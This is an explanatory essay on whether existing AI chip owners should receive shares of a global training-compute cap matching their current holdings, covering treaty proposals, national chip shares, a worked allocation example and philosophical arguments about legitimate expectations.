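# Grandfathering AI compute: should existing chip owners get matching shares of a global training cap?

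## What grandfathering AI compute means and whom it would favour

Grandfathering divides a limited right according to what each party used or held in the past. Governments have allocated pollution permits and fishing quotas this way. In artificial intelligence, the right would cover compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. If states agreed to limit the compute used for training, they would have to decide how to divide the permitted amount. Grandfathering would give the largest shares to the states or firms that already own the most chips.

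No group of states has agreed to such a limit. Several groups of researchers have drafted one, but their drafts differ on whether the limit leaves anything to divide, which has to be settled before asking how to divide it fairly.

### Compute, chips and the reasons for a cap

In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the billions or trillions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Researchers measure the computation used for both in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. Leading developers do this work on thousands of specialised AI chips at once. One such chip, Nvidia's H100, costs about $40,000, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Other chips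 are faster or slower, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the performance of an H100 counts as two.

The most drastic case for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want states to halt progress towards systems substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody can yet give such a system the goals its makers intend. They add that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, while governments already impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely.

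The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a delay more than a halt. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence until 2040. The group fears a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. A follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow that loop by a factor of about six (range 3.5 to 8).

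These proposals target compute because inspectors can find chips, which are expensive physical objects made by few companies. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the factory owners. Ideas are harder to count, and one commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, in which case limits on giant clusters would only buy time. People also propose caps for reasons other than risk. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable limits to reward efficiency. They say the cost and energy use of ever larger models have pushed academics and smaller companies to the margins.

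### A ceiling needs no shares, a total does

A treaty can limit each training run, the supply of chips, or the total training everyone does in a year.

Scher and colleagues apply the cap to each training run. Their draft would prohibit any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have exceeded it. But the limit is the same for everyone, and a run in California doesn't reduce the compute allowed for a run in Hangzhou or Nairobi, so nobody needs a share.

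Under an equal ceiling on each training run, large owners can still complete more runs than small ones. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the same danger, has a treaty draft with the same two thresholds. According to its notes, 16 H100s working at half their theoretical speed reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in about two years. At that speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days for a run at the ceiling, and 100,000 would need less than three hours. The owner of the 100,000 chips could in principle finish some 3,000 such runs a year, against about 30 for the owner of 1,000. Under the MIRI draft each of those runs would need approval, so the authorities could limit how many took place. If they limited the yearly total, however, they would be rationing runs and would have to decide how many approvals each owner gets.

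A limit on chip supply immediately raises the question of who gets the chips. The AI Futures Project lists "GPU Arms Control" among the alternatives to its own plan, meaning agreements under which countries limit either their stock of AI chips or the flow of new ones. If the world's factories may ship only a limited number of chips a year, more chips for one buyer means fewer for the others. Negotiators could set quotas or leave the division to the market, which would also allocate the chips, mostly to the richest buyers.

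The remaining option is a training cap in the full sense, an agreed limit on the total compute that may go into training. If the yearly total is *T*, each party *i* receives a fraction *s* of it and may use up to *sT*, with the fractions adding up to one. Because the total is fixed, any compute added to one party's share must come from the others. Grandfathering becomes relevant under this kind of cap, as do rival rules such as equal shares per person.

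### The forms a grandfathering rule can take

The simplest version gives each holder a matching share of the cap, equal to its share of the world's AI chips on the baseline date, the day inspectors count holdings. A country with *c* of the world's *C* H100-equivalents on that day gets *c/C* of the cap. If the cap is below what existing chips could do, every holder takes the same proportional cut. For example, a cap at half of capacity lets each holder train with half of its chips.

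Three further terms come from the debate over greenhouse-gas emissions, where philosophers have argued about grandfathering for decades. Under absolute grandfathering, shares depend only on past use or existing holdings. Moderate grandfathering gives these some weight alongside other considerations, such as population or need. Temporary grandfathering counts them only for a limited period. A declining share is temporary in this sense, since it starts from existing holdings and moves to another rule over a fixed number of years. A rule can be both moderate and temporary, for example by giving holdings half the weight for ten years.

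How long a share lasts matters more for chips than for farmland. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that most AI chips probably break after about five years of use. That is one person's estimate, not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, a permanent matching share would outlast the chips it was based on. By the tenth year, the holder would be training on new hardware with an allowance calculated from chips that had mostly broken.

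Which companies benefit can also depend on whether permission follows past use or existing holdings. A rule based on holdings would give permission to a cloud company that owns many chips but rents them out and trains little itself, while a rule based on past training would give it to an AI developer that has trained a famous model but owns no chips. This reference uses the matching share, which follows holdings, as its standard case because treaty inspectors would be counting chips anyway.

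The notice date is the first day on which owners could reasonably have foreseen a cap, and it may fall well before the baseline date. A legitimate expectation is one that others have a moral or legal duty to take into account. A late entrant is a state or firm that has few chips on the baseline date and wants to train AI later. The main alternative to the matching share is the equal per-capita share, which allocates compute to each country in proportion to its population.

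### How Plan A caps compute

Plan A combines an equal ceiling with something that does need dividing. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which each country publicly declares its compute and the whole world then pauses new training for a time. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centres that both sides may audit. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of these chips. In the early 2030s the existing AI companies start training more capable models again, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. None of these steps requires shares, and neither does the MIRI draft.

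The scenario treats growth limits separately, in a passage quoted by *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The participating countries, which the scenario calls the Consortium, hold their total production of robots and compute to fourfold growth a year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Permits become so scarce that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. According to the blogger Buteau in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and pay a citizens' dividend from the proceeds. The AI Futures Project itself calls cap and trade on the expansion of compute a key part of the plan's industrial policy.

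This would slow the growth of compute but come nowhere near stopping it. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, estimates that total compute under the plan would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He objects that this much hardware would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. With that much growth, shares would depend far more on how future chips are divided than on how today's are.

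The passages that Plan A's reviewers quote give the growth limit and the American total of 5 billion, but no rule that connects them. The AI Futures Project does not mention the split between countries in its list of unfinished work either; its concern about the caps is that robots, unlike chips, have no natural unit of performance. The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and sees no obvious point on which China and the United States would agree. A per-capita limit would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country has at the time of the agreement.

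For chips, those positions would be reversed. The United States leads, so it would benefit from quotas based on existing holdings, and China would have a motive to object. An American negotiator who wanted existing holdings to determine quotas for chips but not for robots would need a reason other than the United States being ahead in chips and behind in robots, because that would not persuade China.

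Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, cites the scenario's phrase about nations "weighted by bargaining clout" and argues that the plan offers a channel for the use of force instead of a procedure. The phrase concerns which training practices to ban, so it does not show how the plan would set quotas, though it is consistent with a plan that leaves the hardest numbers to negotiation.

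The fourfold limit may itself determine how compute is divided, depending on how one reads it. If it applies to each country separately, a country that starts at 75 units may go to 300, one at 15 may go to 60, and one at zero stays at zero. The proportions stay the same however long the growth continues, so a uniform growth rate amounts to a matching share renewed every year, which is grandfathering even if it isn't called that. If the limit applies to the Consortium's total instead, the division among countries stays open. The reviewer's doubts about a natural split make sense only on this second reading.

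### Keeping the chip, losing the permission

Objections to a cap often confuse title to a chip with permission to train on it. Title is the right to possess the chip, sell it, rent it out and put it to any lawful use. Training is one of those uses, but a cap can remove permission to train while the owner keeps title to the chip.

The treaty draft on If Anyone Builds It does this deliberately. It would bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, into a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, provided that the national government and an international agency monitor them. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger centre, with their owners continuing to use the chips remotely. The drafters do not consider this onerous because cloud customers already work this way. Owners could keep running old models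 or doing work unrelated to AI. Governments would not take ownership of the chips, although chips could be destroyed if a country persisted in violating the treaty.

The drafters give three reasons for the figure of 16 chips. Very few private individuals own that many, so the rule would barely affect hobbyists. Anyone with fewer chips could reach the lower training threshold in a week or so, but would need years to reach the prohibited one. Smaller clusters are also harder to find. The drafters think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but expect them to have difficulty finding one with fewer than 100.

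A company with 100 H100s, worth roughly $3 million at those prices, would still own them after the treaty. It could rent them to customers who run existing models, and if demand for inference is strong, the rent may hardly fall. But if the chips were worth buying only for large training runs, they would lose most of their value. The company's loss is the difference between what the chips are worth with training and without it, which could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost their full value. Since the company keeps its chips, this loss is an effect of regulation rather than confiscation.

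A party can also hold a permit without owning any chips. A university, for example, could rent machines from a cloud company. Plan A separates ownership from permission at the level of the firm, so a company can own its data centre and still have to buy permits at auction for any expansion. A treaty could therefore grandfather *countries*, giving each a national cap in line with its chips, while each government sold the permits at home and grandfathered no company. Chip owners would then pay for something that a firm-level matching share would have given them for free. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) lists state-issued compute permits among the tools for spreading the gains from AI, but a government cannot easily use them this way after giving them all to incumbents.

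### Who holds the chips

The most cited estimate by country comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, April 2025). It covers about 500 large AI systems and places about 75 percent of their total performance in the United States and about 15 percent in China, which leaves about 10 percent for everyone else. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a November 2025 proposal for middle powers to build frontier models together, also puts the American share at approximately 75 percent, but it uses the word "controls", which could refer to location, ownership or legal authority. This second figure may add little evidence, since it could be based on the first.

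The figures of Pilz and colleagues imply an American lead over China of 5 to 1, while a 2026 estimate puts it between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Several things could explain the difference. Pilz and colleagues worked from systems they could identify, which they estimated covered 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, and secrecy makes any sample of Chinese clusters less certain. A count of supercomputers also leaves out chips in smaller installations. Estimates by owner credit American and Chinese firms with their data centres abroad, while estimates by location do not. The lead may also have grown, because American companies have bought chips very rapidly while US export controls restricted sales to China. If American capacity tripled in a year and Chinese capacity grew by half, a ratio of 5 to 1 would become 10 to 1. Growth alone could therefore explain the difference, but the two estimates are not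 enough to show that it does.

Companies own most of this hardware. Pilz and colleagues put the private share of performance in their dataset at about 80 percent, up from about 40 percent in 2019. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy expect America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP. Spending is an imperfect guide to holdings, because part of the money goes into buildings and power, and chips arrive months after a company orders them. Still, it shows that a few firms own most of "the American share", and a treaty that counts chips by country would not settle what those firms get.

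When a company builds a data centre abroad, its chips are owned in one country and located in another. Growiec and colleagues include a separate term in their economic model for the fraction of a country's machines that foreigners own, because the rent on those machines leaves the country. Training permits could leave in the same way. If the treaty credits the host country, a state that attracted foreign data centres with cheap power and land receives the right to train. If it credits the owner, that right goes to the company's home state, even though the host supplied the electricity.

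### A worked example

This illustration assumes a training cap of 100 permits. It takes the rough division of 75, 15 and 10 percent as the holdings located in the United States, China and the rest of the world. Their population shares are about 4, 17 and 79 percent.

Two further columns use invented figures for ownership and orders to show how the method of counting changes the result. In the count by owner, American firms own 4 of the 10 units outside the two big countries, and Chinese firms own 1. In the count with orders, buyers are waiting for another 50 units, of which 42 will go to the United States, 2 to China and 6 elsewhere.

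| | Matching share by location | Matching share by owner | Matching share by location, with chips on order | Equal per-capita share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 79 | 78 | 4 |
| China | 15 | 16 | 11 | 17 |
| Rest of the world | 10 | 5 | 11 | 79 |

The United States would get 75 permits under the matching share but 4 under the equal per-capita share. Nearly all of the difference would go to countries other than the United States and China. Per person, the matching share gives an American about 19 times the world average, a Chinese citizen slightly less than the average, and everyone else about an eighth of it.

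China would receive 15 permits under grandfathering and 17 under an equal per-capita split, so on these figures it has almost nothing at stake in the choice. But that depends heavily on the estimate of its current holdings. If the rest of the world keeps 10 units and the United States and China hold the other 90 at a ratio of 9 to 1, China's holdings fall to 9. At 12 to 1, they fall to 7. An equal per-capita split would then give China roughly twice as many permits as grandfathering, or more. Whether China has any reason to oppose grandfathering could therefore depend on a dispute among analysts about supercomputer counts.

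Allocating by owner instead of location hardly changes the two leaders' shares in this example, but it halves the rest of the world's. Within that group, the loss would fall on countries that host foreign-owned data centres. A country with no data centres receives nothing under either method, and most late entrants would be in this position.

Counting chips on order mainly hurts China here, lowering its share from 15 to 11. Orders would matter more in a faster-growing market. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind frontier models doubles every six months. At that pace the total quadruples in a year, so three quarters of the year-end total is new. A baseline date one year later would therefore count mostly new chips, and including firm orders would in effect move the date forward. The rule would also have to define an order, because a signed and paid contract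 is easier to recognise as one than a memorandum of understanding.

The allocation rule also affects how many permits holders could use on their own chips. Suppose the cap allows half of what existing chips could do, so there are 100 permits for 200 units of capacity. Under the matching share, everyone has enough chips to use all their permits: the United States has 75 permits for 150 units of capacity, China 15 for 30, and the rest of the world 10 for 20. Under the equal per-capita share, the United States has only 4 permits for its 150 units, while the rest of the world has 79 permits for its 20. At least 59 permits would go unused unless their holders could sell them or rent American machines. If trade is free, much of the training might happen in the same data centres under both rules, and the choice between them would mostly determine who pays whom. If the treaty forbids trade, the equal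 per-capita share would also keep training well below the agreed cap.

Suppose, finally, that one American company owns 15 percent of the world's chips. If firms received matching shares, the company would get 15 permits, as many as all of China. If states received them instead, the United States would get 75 permits, and the company would get none unless Washington gave or sold it some.

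## The defense from legitimate expectations

In the worked example, the United States received 75 of 100 training permits under a matching share and 4 under an equal per-capita share. An American negotiator could defend the larger share by appealing to what chip owners expected when they invested. They bought expensive hardware while the law let them train any model they liked, and they made plans on that basis. If a treaty then gave most of the permits to people who had bought no chips, the owners could complain that governments had changed the rules after they had invested.

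Philosophers discuss this complaint as a question of legitimate expectations, mostly in connection with greenhouse gases. Lazou (2023), in *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves*, notes that philosophers have overwhelmingly rejected earlier arguments for grandfathering emissions, and describes legitimate expectations as an emerging way to deal with the losses a transition causes. The economist H. M. Oliver had already written in 1940 about how people across the political spectrum appeal to established expectations, but according to Persad (2015), in *On H. M. Oliver’s “Established Expectations and American Economic Policies”*, nobody had cited his article since.

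### Rawls and Buchanan on relying on institutions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that people acquire claims by doing things that existing arrangements encourage. Suppose a government offers a pension to anyone who teaches in a remote school for twenty years. A teacher who does so has a claim to that pension, even if nobody could have said beforehand that she deserved exactly that sum. The scheme created the claim, and the other members of society "are bound to meet" her expectation. But Rawls was describing what happens under just institutions.

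Most actual institutions fall short of that, so reformers need to know what they owe to people who relied on unjust ones. Buchanan (1975), in *Distributive Justice and Legitimate Expectations*, took Rawls to mean that expectations are legitimate only if the institutions behind them are just, and objected to the result. Rawls judged inequalities by whether they help the worst-off people in society as much as possible. If someone discovers a better way of helping them, the old arrangement becomes unjust at once, and expectations formed under it lose their legitimacy "just as instantaneously". On this reading, if a government replaced the scheme with a fairer one in the teacher's nineteenth year, it would owe her nothing for her expectation, although she had relied on the old scheme in good faith.

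Brown, in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, doubts that Rawls held this view. Rawls wrote that just institutions make expectations legitimate, but he never wrote that unjust institutions cannot. He also valued people's ability to make and carry out long-term plans, so Brown thinks he would have wanted reformers to protect it. However, Persad (2017) argues in *Downward mobility and Rawlsian justice* that a Rawlsian society would rightly give no special protection to people who lose their economic position, and that Rawls's concept of legitimate expectations does not supply any. Incumbents therefore cannot rely on Rawls alone to justify keeping an advantage.

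### The expectation to keep emitting

Meyer and Sanklecha (2011), in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, accept that emissions in rich countries are unjustly high, given how far they exceed an equal share. In 2000 the average person emitted 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, with averages of 11.4 tonnes in industrialised countries and 2.1 in developing ones. To keep warming between 2.0 and 2.4°C, the world average would have to fall to between 0.6 and 2 tonnes. With equal shares, people in industrialised countries would have to cut their emissions by 82 to 95 percent. But they expect to continue emitting at roughly their current level, and have chosen careers, homes and family sizes accordingly. The paper examines whether that expectation has any moral standing.

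The answer depends partly on whether people have good grounds for the prediction, a condition Meyer and Sanklecha call epistemic legitimacy. The prediction has to describe the present accurately, and there must be no good reason to expect radical change. They think it meets both requirements, because emissions in rich countries are plainly high and the rules under which people live there have long been stable. Climate change doesn't undermine the prediction as long as states can respond within their established legal systems. They concede in a footnote that the expectation would no longer be epistemically legitimate if the response required a revolution in production and ways of life.

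Political legitimacy concerns whether the state may justifiably force people to emit less. Meyer and Sanklecha assume that the industrialised countries are legitimate states with legitimate legal systems. Such states may enforce their laws, but those laws currently permit high emissions, so nobody may justifiably force people to emit less. By the same reasoning, a legitimate state may end the expectation by passing a legitimate law against high emissions.

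The law permits many wrong acts, so Meyer and Sanklecha treat moral permissibility separately. Someone may correctly predict that a forgetful friend will never ask for a loan back, and still do wrong by keeping the money. They propose four conditions under which a person may act on an expectation, and assume for simplicity that meeting any one of them is enough.

The epistemic condition excuses people who could not reasonably have known that their emissions were unjust. Meyer and Sanklecha think this excuse ended in 1995 at the latest, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its second report. The compatibility condition excuses conduct if people can reasonably disagree about whether it is wrong. They think people can reasonably disagree about much of climate policy, such as how far to cut emissions and how far to adapt to warming, but not about whether emissions in rich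 countries must fall substantially. So neither condition excuses the typical emitter.

She does better under the other two conditions. The possibility condition permits an act if no available alternative is morally better. This favors her because one person's restraint will almost certainly make no difference to the climate. According to the cost condition, morality does not demand a sacrifice out of proportion to the good it would do. A student who planned for a low-emission life might turn down a distant university, and later a distant job, while everyone around her accepted such offers.

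Meyer and Sanklecha qualify this heavily. People should still make cuts that leave their way of life intact. They may also have to give up some luxury emissions if this would help bring about a just climate regime, although Meyer and Sanklecha think one person's example is unlikely to do so. People should also not waste a scarce resource. If two bulbs give identical light, a person should use the one that causes fewer emissions, and someone who flies across the world to relax should consider whether a shorter trip would do. So a person may be permitted to continue her way of life even though her present emissions are impermissible.

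The position changes again when states impose a collective solution, because they may force people to comply if the solution is legitimate. The earlier expectation still counts, since legitimate institutions helped to create it, but frustrating it is a drawback to be weighed. Meyer and Sanklecha say they are not claiming that people ought to be allowed to fulfil it. They ask for the least disruptive solution that still deals effectively with climate change. In a shorter report from the same project, *The significance of legitimate expectations for climate justice* (2011), they call an expectation legitimate if nobody can blame a person for having it. They suggest that the expectation of continued high emissions is legitimate only until an authority imposes a collective solution. This is a problem for grandfathering, since a cap is such a solution.

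### Why no single level is the legitimate one

A government that wanted to respect people's expectations would still have to know how much they may legitimately expect. *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice* (Meyer and Sanklecha, 2014) compares two kinds of theory. In an authority-based theory, an expectation is legitimate if it rests on the legitimate actions of a legitimate state. In a justice-based theory, legitimacy depends on whether the thing a person expects is just, or whether the institutions that led her to expect it are. Both kinds of theory can rule out some expectations, but neither can single out one level of personal emissions as the only legitimate one.

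Under justice-based theories, a government could enforce one level on everybody only if it could identify conclusively what justice requires and show people who disagree that they are wrong. This is hard for the global total and harder for its division. This bar is arguably too high, because legislatures regularly settle disputed questions without conclusive proof. But authority-based theories also leave the level open, since a legitimate state could lawfully choose any of several levels. Meyer and Sanklecha conclude that people hold differing but equally legitimate expectations, and that governments should consider all of them both when justifying a solution and when deciding how to introduce it.

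People who own no chips also have expectations about compute. An American company expects to keep training on its machines, and a start-up in Nairobi expects to buy chips next year and compete with it. Both rely on the fact that anyone who can pay may buy chips and train with them. A cap at half of existing capacity would frustrate the American company's expectation even if the start-up never bought anything. A matching share gives weight to the company's expectation and none to the start-up's, so defenders of matching shares must explain why an expectation counts only after its holder has bought hardware.

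Jeremy Bentham, whose work on property Brown discusses, offers a possible explanation. Bentham thought that losing something one expected to keep causes a special "pain of disappointment", and that lawmakers should give it extra weight. The company would lose training capacity it has already organised its business around, while the start-up would lose only a prospect. This is a reasonable argument for treating the two differently, though start-up founders who have already quit their jobs and hired staff would be disappointed too.

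### The argument restated for a chip owner

Suppose a company lawfully buys 10,000 H100s for $400 million. The government gives it a tax break and a fast connection to the power grid, and ministers publicly praise the investment. The company signs a ten-year electricity contract and promises its customers a new model every year. Three years later, states agree on a training cap. The table sets out the argument in numbered steps, for a person with high emissions and for this company.

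| | A person in a rich country | The chip owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High emissions are normal, and she has no good reason to expect a radical change. | Large training runs are normal, and the company has no good reason to expect a cap. |
| 2 | The laws of a legitimate state permit her emissions. | The laws of a legitimate state permit its training runs. |
| 3 | On her own, she has no morally better option, or only a disproportionately costly one. | The same is true of the company, because its rivals would go on training. |
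| 4 | Institutions in her country helped to create her expectation, and she has built her life around it. | The government encouraged the purchase, and the company has signed long contracts. |
| 5 | Therefore anyone designing a limit must give weight to her expectation. | Therefore anyone designing a cap must give weight to the company's expectation. |
| 6 | Giving it weight means dividing emissions in line with past emissions. | Giving it weight means granting a matching share. |

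Meyer and Sanklecha defend something close to the first five steps for emissions. An advocate of grandfathering has to add the sixth.

### Testing the premises

Whether the company had reason to expect a cap depends on what was publicly known when it bought the chips. Meyer and Sanklecha acknowledge that their argument implies that people have good reason to think a fair and effective climate regime is unlikely to arrive soon. Similarly, the company would have the best grounds for predicting no cap if governments seemed incapable of agreeing on one. If it then paid lobbyists to prevent an agreement, its grounds would be even better, but it would be odd if that also strengthened its moral claim.

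The emitter in Meyer and Sanklecha's paper expects to continue emitting at a certain *level*, but a matching share protects a *proportion*. Under a cap at half of existing capacity, the company could train with only 5,000 of its 10,000 chips, which would still defeat its plan to use them all. The company is also unlikely to have planned on holding a fixed proportion of world training, since rivals were buying chips too. A proportional cut may be a fair way to spread disappointment among existing owners, but that does not show why they should come before everybody else.

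The premise about legal permission is true of the company but establishes little, because a law that permits training today is rarely a promise to permit it for the next decade. If parking on a street is free this year, residents who buy a second car don't gain a right to park it there for free as long as it lasts. The company would be in a stronger position if the government had signed a contract guaranteeing that it could use its chips for training. A tax break contains no such guarantee, and neither does an electricity contract with a private supplier, however long.

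The third premise, that the company had no better option, is less plausible for large chip owners than for individuals. One person's emissions barely change the world total, but a company with 15 percent of the world's chips, like the one in the worked example, could noticeably reduce global training by stopping. An owner of 10,000 chips has a smaller effect, though still a larger one than a student choosing a university. The company may reply that its rivals would quickly take its place, so stopping would ruin it without making anyone safer. If so, it had an excuse for continuing before the cap, but that excuse weakens once everyone has to comply. Meyer and Sanklecha make the same point about emissions: when most people comply, complying puts each of them at less of a disadvantage relative to others.

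Their qualifications about waste also apply to training. If the company could serve its customers with an existing model, or train a new one with half the computation, it would not need its full former allowance to keep its promises. A rule that matched permits to chips would ignore this and reward wasteful owners as much as careful ones.

Official encouragement is the most promising part of the company's case. In Brown's own theory, which concerns public administration, an expectation is legitimate if and only if a government agency was responsible for creating it, after taking on responsibility for the decision in question. The agency may create the expectation intentionally or through negligence, for example by failing to warn people that a practice they rely on is about to change. It may also create an expectation inadvertently, by repeatedly granting a benefit, although Brown then limits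 the legitimate expectation to matters of procedure, such as a hearing. In each case the agency has a prima facie duty to fulfil the expectation, meaning that other considerations can outweigh the duty.

By this standard, much of the encouragement in the example would not count. The office that approved the grid connection had no authority over a future training cap. A minister's speech in praise of AI might lead investors to expect a friendly government, but it gives them no grounds to expect a particular FLOP allowance in ten years. The company would have a better claim if the agency that regulates training had told it that no limit was coming, or had known about a planned limit and let it buy chips without warning it. But Brown's theory covers administrative policies and decisions, and would have to be extended to cover treaties and the laws that implement them.

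Even if the company has a good claim, the claim must be against somebody. Rawls described the claims of people who take part in the same arrangements. The American government encouraged the company and perhaps collected taxes from it, so it is the natural party to answer for a broken assurance. Kenya's government gave no such encouragement, yet every extra permit for the American company leaves fewer for everyone else, including Kenyans. The United States could honour its assurance from its own resources, for instance by giving the company some of the American permits. If it instead sought a larger *national* share on the same ground, it would be asking other countries to give up permits to keep American promises.

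Giving weight to an expectation does not by itself justify granting a matching share. Meyer and Sanklecha ask for the least disruptive effective solution, which could be a slower start or money for the electricity contract, as well as a share of the cap. An advocate of a matching share has to show that the alternatives would give the expectation too little weight.

### Expectations that put others at risk

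Suppose a factory has lawfully poured solvent into a river for thirty years and has budgeted for thirty more. If the government finds that the solvent poisons people downstream, the owner may reasonably ask for time to install filters, but his expectation doesn't entitle him to go on poisoning them. Chip owners may be in the same position if AI training endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

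Meyer and Sanklecha do not think that serious harm automatically makes an expectation illegitimate. They defend the expectation even though they accept that excessive emissions threaten future people's basic rights to health and subsistence. Their defence relies on each person's contribution being small, so it would not cover someone whose single act could cause a disaster. In one of their own examples, a person throws a lit match into an oil tanker without knowing that it will explode, and they say she ought to have known. A very large training run may be more like throwing that match than like heating one household.

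Uncertainty about the danger partly favours chip owners. Meyer and Sanklecha could appeal to a scientific consensus on emissions and dismiss disagreement with it as unreasonable. Experts disagree far more about the danger from AI than about whether greenhouse gases warm the planet. Chip owners may therefore satisfy the compatibility condition, which emitters failed, if reasonable people disagree about whether their training runs are too dangerous. But the 10 percent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues cite would ordinarily be more than enough reason for precaution. Disagreement over whether the chance is 1 percent or 20 percent would not make the training acceptable if even 1 percent were too high a risk.

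The objection from risk defeats any claim to train above a cap that states have set for good safety reasons, but it does not settle who may use the training allowed under the cap, which is assumed to be safe enough to permit. An owner could concede that the old level of training was too dangerous and still ask for a large share of the permitted amount. However, this concession weakens the owner's moral claim, because the expectation arose from an activity that, with hindsight, nobody should have carried on at that scale. It is hard to see why a party that contributed more to the danger should deserve a larger share.

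### The circularity objection

The defence is meant to help states decide how to divide training permits justly. The American negotiator argues that the United States should receive 75 permits because American owners legitimately expected to use their chips, and that this expectation was legitimate because the law allowing anyone to train without limit was just. But the negotiator is assuming that training should go to whoever can buy the most chips, which is the point in dispute.

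Culp (2011), in *Comment on Lukas Meyer and Pranay Sanklecha*, raises a closely related difficulty. Because Meyer and Sanklecha assume that the state and its laws are legitimate, the political legitimacy of an expectation depends only on whether the law permits acting on it. Culp proposes asking instead whether a state can permit the conduct and still count as legitimate. He compares this with the private financing of political campaigns, where people who question the practice's legitimacy know that it is legal but want to know whether a government can justifiably exercise power over its citizens while it continues.

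Culp also finds a possible conflict among Meyer and Sanklecha's assumptions. They hold that rich countries are legitimate states, that these countries' laws permit unjustly high emissions, and that a legitimate state must satisfy some conditions of justice. If permitting those emissions is a grave enough injustice to future people, the states may fail the conditions and lose their legitimacy. Culp doesn't claim that they do, because that depends on how serious one judges the injustice to be. For compute, a state that knowingly let companies run a substantial risk of killing everyone would be more likely to fail these conditions than one that allowed a somewhat unfair distribution of chips.

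Meyer and Sanklecha can escape the circle by requiring institutions to be only *just enough*, rather than fully just, to create legitimate expectations. Citizens can rely on a tax law passed by an elected parliament, for example, even if the law is somewhat unfair. One can then judge whether the United States is a legitimate state without first knowing the just division of compute. But this solution considerably weakens the chip owner's defense, because if a reasonably just state can create an expectation by permitting training, it can also end one by joining a cap. Brown draws this conclusion about carbon limits. On Meyer and Sanklecha's account, a legitimate government that restricts emissions by legitimate means does not frustrate a legitimate expectation, because the expectation is no longer legitimate.

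Another way to avoid the circularity is to use expectations only to choose among divisions that are already just, since there may be more than one. Suppose negotiators agree that any American share between 4 and 20 permits would be just. The expectations of American owners could then be a reason to choose 20. This argument is not circular, because the range does not depend on expectations. But expectations cannot justify raising the American share from 20 to 75. An advocate of 75 needs an independent argument that 75 is within the just range.

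Brown's responsibility-based theory avoids the problem because it does not require a legitimate expectation to be just or to rest on just laws. An expectation is legitimate if an agency created it while responsible for the decision. Because such an expectation can be unjust, Brown treats the resulting duty as prima facie. If an agency led a company to expect an unjustly large allowance, the company would have a genuine grievance against the agency, but justice to others could still outweigh it.

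### Green's case for dropping the concept

In *Legal transitions without legitimate expectations*, the political theorist Fergus Green (2020) argues that governments can judge changes in the law better without the concept of legitimate expectations. He accepts that tacit understandings can create obligations between individuals. Two housemates who have taken turns cooking on Fridays, for example, may owe each other dinner even if neither promised it. But a legislature makes general rules for millions of people and has no such understanding with each of them. Green also sees no general standard by which the law ought to stay as it is.

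He also objects to theories that give people a claim whether or not they expected the law to stay the same. Such theories appeal to our sympathy for disappointed hopes, but the claim must rest on something other than expectation. Theories that require the expectation to be just face a different problem, which he illustrates with slavery. Slaveholders had legal title and surely expected to keep it. If their expectation was illegitimate because slavery was unjust, then the injustice of slavery already decides the case, and the expectation adds nothing to the argument.

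A defender can answer Green's point about impersonal legislation more easily for chips than for carbon. A handful of companies own much of the hardware and, unlike millions of drivers, they can meet ministers and negotiate individual agreements. Over time, they and the government might well come to share a norm against sudden changes in the rules. But that norm would entitle the companies to notice of a change, which is much less than a permanent share of the world's training.

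A promise can explain why someone has a claim even if they expected nothing. If a government promises a company that it may use its chips for ten years, the government gives up its freedom to decide otherwise, and the company has a claim even if its managers never believed the promise. But a promise binds only if whoever made it had the right to decide the matter. Washington can promise a company a subsidy from its own budget, but not a share of a global total that belongs partly to other countries.

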